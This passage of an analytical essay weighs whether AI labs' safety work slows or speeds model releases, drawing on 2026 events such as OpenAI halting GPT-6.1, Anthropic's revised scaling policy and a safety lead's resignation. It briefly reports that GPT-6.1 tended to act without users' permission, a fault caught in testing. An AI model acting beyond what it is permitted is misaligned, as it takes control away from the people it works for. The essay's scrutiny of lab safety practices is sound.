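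Timing may also have made the decision easier. OpenAI announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while companies were under pressure over misbehaving agents. The specific test failures Jain named support the safety reasons, but OpenAI might not have stopped the model over the same failures when companies were under less pressure.

Competitors kept releasing models. *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same day. Sonnet 5.5 was approaching the hacking ability of Anthropic's stronger models, so the company gave it safeguards already built for them. Reusing safeguards is one plausible way for safety work to save time, since the first model to reach a threshold has to wait for new safeguards but later models can use existing ones. This saves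 time only compared with building the safeguards again, and it saves less if each new model brings a new danger.

### How labs describe the trade-off

In 2026 OpenAI mostly described safety work as slowing it down but worthwhile. It wrote in August that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". In November, according to EconoTimes, it said that demanding stronger evidence slows releases but gives it more confidence to go ahead. These statements are somewhat credible because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own delays to customers. But OpenAI was also answering criticism of its agents at the time and, like Facebook after its 2019 privacy settlement, had reason to show that it was making sacrifices to be cautious.

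*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it dropped GPT-6.1, argues that labs should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the kind of evidence-based argument that engineers make for aircraft or nuclear plants, but OpenAI concedes that nobody can yet make one as rigorous for AI.

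Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, contained an even firmer condition. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary by thezvi, says the new version is built around flexibility and broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A flexible policy can spare a lab a pointless delay when an old rule no longer fits, but it is less useful for predicting what the lab will do.

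Competitors' releases can also affect these conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's revised framework allowed it to consider releasing a model with critical risk if another lab had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above medium risk. Anthropic's current policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. If one lab's fast release leads another to loosen its rules, both save time, but the public has less protection from both labs' models.

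The labs come closest to treating safety as a commercial advantage when they advertise it as a product feature. OpenAI introduced Astra as its most intelligent and most aligned system, where "aligned" means behaving as its developers intend. A business that lets an agent handle its email has good reason to pay for one that asks before acting. As with privacy programmes, this demand could speed up adoption but not release.

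### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and published his reasons in *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026. He complained that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices and slows down when needed.

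Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Software teams can work this way because they can easily reverse most of their changes, but OpenAI can't undo a break-in at another company.

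The launch schedule gives some support to his complaint about haste. GPT-6.1 was due four to eight weeks after GPT-6, so another 27 days of work on new safeguards would have taken up between about half and nearly all of that gap. OpenAI also revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, to clarify how it had built some tests and say more about their limits. That could be a sign of rushed writing or an ordinary response to readers' questions.

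OpenAI's strongest evidence in reply is that it had dropped GPT-6.1 five days before the essay appeared. This shows that the company will act on a bad test result, but Robinson was worried about whether staff have time to look for problems that the standard tests miss, so both sides could be right.

Robinson knew the schedule of a dozen launches firsthand, so his account deserves more weight than an outsider's impression. But the published accounts of his essay don't specify how many days any test took or which tests the company cut short. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four other people in senior safety or ethics roles who had left OpenAI by August, though their reasons for leaving may differ from his.

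### Presenting safety work as a source of speed

Safety staff have practical reasons to tell colleagues that their work makes releases faster. They need computing power, engineers' time and early access to models, and the people who control these are often responsible for launch dates. A product manager who expects the safety team to prevent a late crisis may involve it while the model is still in training, when faults are easier to fix. Belief in the claim could therefore make it partly true. The claim also links safety to faster releases, which customers already want.

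The argument that safety work saves time works best for faults that hurt the lab's own users. GPT-6.1's tendency to act without permission was both a safety problem and a defect in a product meant to do people's work for them. Catching it probably spared OpenAI complaints and repairs. Safeguards against criminals mostly benefit people who may never use the model, and they can slow down paying customers, as OpenAI warned that Astra's would. A lab that justified safety work only by the time it saved would have little reason to protect people who don't use its model, unless it expected a lawsuit or a ban.

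Managers may also take the claim literally and judge the safety team by how quickly models come out. By that standard, the team that stopped GPT-6.1 failed. Managers could shorten the tests and see launches speed up at once, while the harm might not appear for a long time. Suppose thorough testing catches a serious fault in one launch out of twelve, and a lab cuts the tests that would have caught it. The chance that the next six launches all go well is (11/12)⁶, or about 59%, so the lab would probably see six faster launches with no serious fault and conclude that the tests had been a waste of time.

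Supporters of the claim can answer that describing safety work as a cost protects it no better, because companies also cut costs. A manager who hears every month that the tests are expensive will look for cheaper ones. Neither description protects the work if a lab wants to release sooner.

A condition for slowing down that is set in advance might work better, since staff then don't have to argue for each delay. The one good example is OpenAI's framework, which required the company to slow down once a model might be Critical. OpenAI did so in August 2026. Axios reports that Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the pause and argued that labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than wait for a fixed period. Her approach avoids delay for its own sake, but the lab still decides how much time is enough, and Axios adds that there is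 no assurance OpenAI or Anthropic will take that time.
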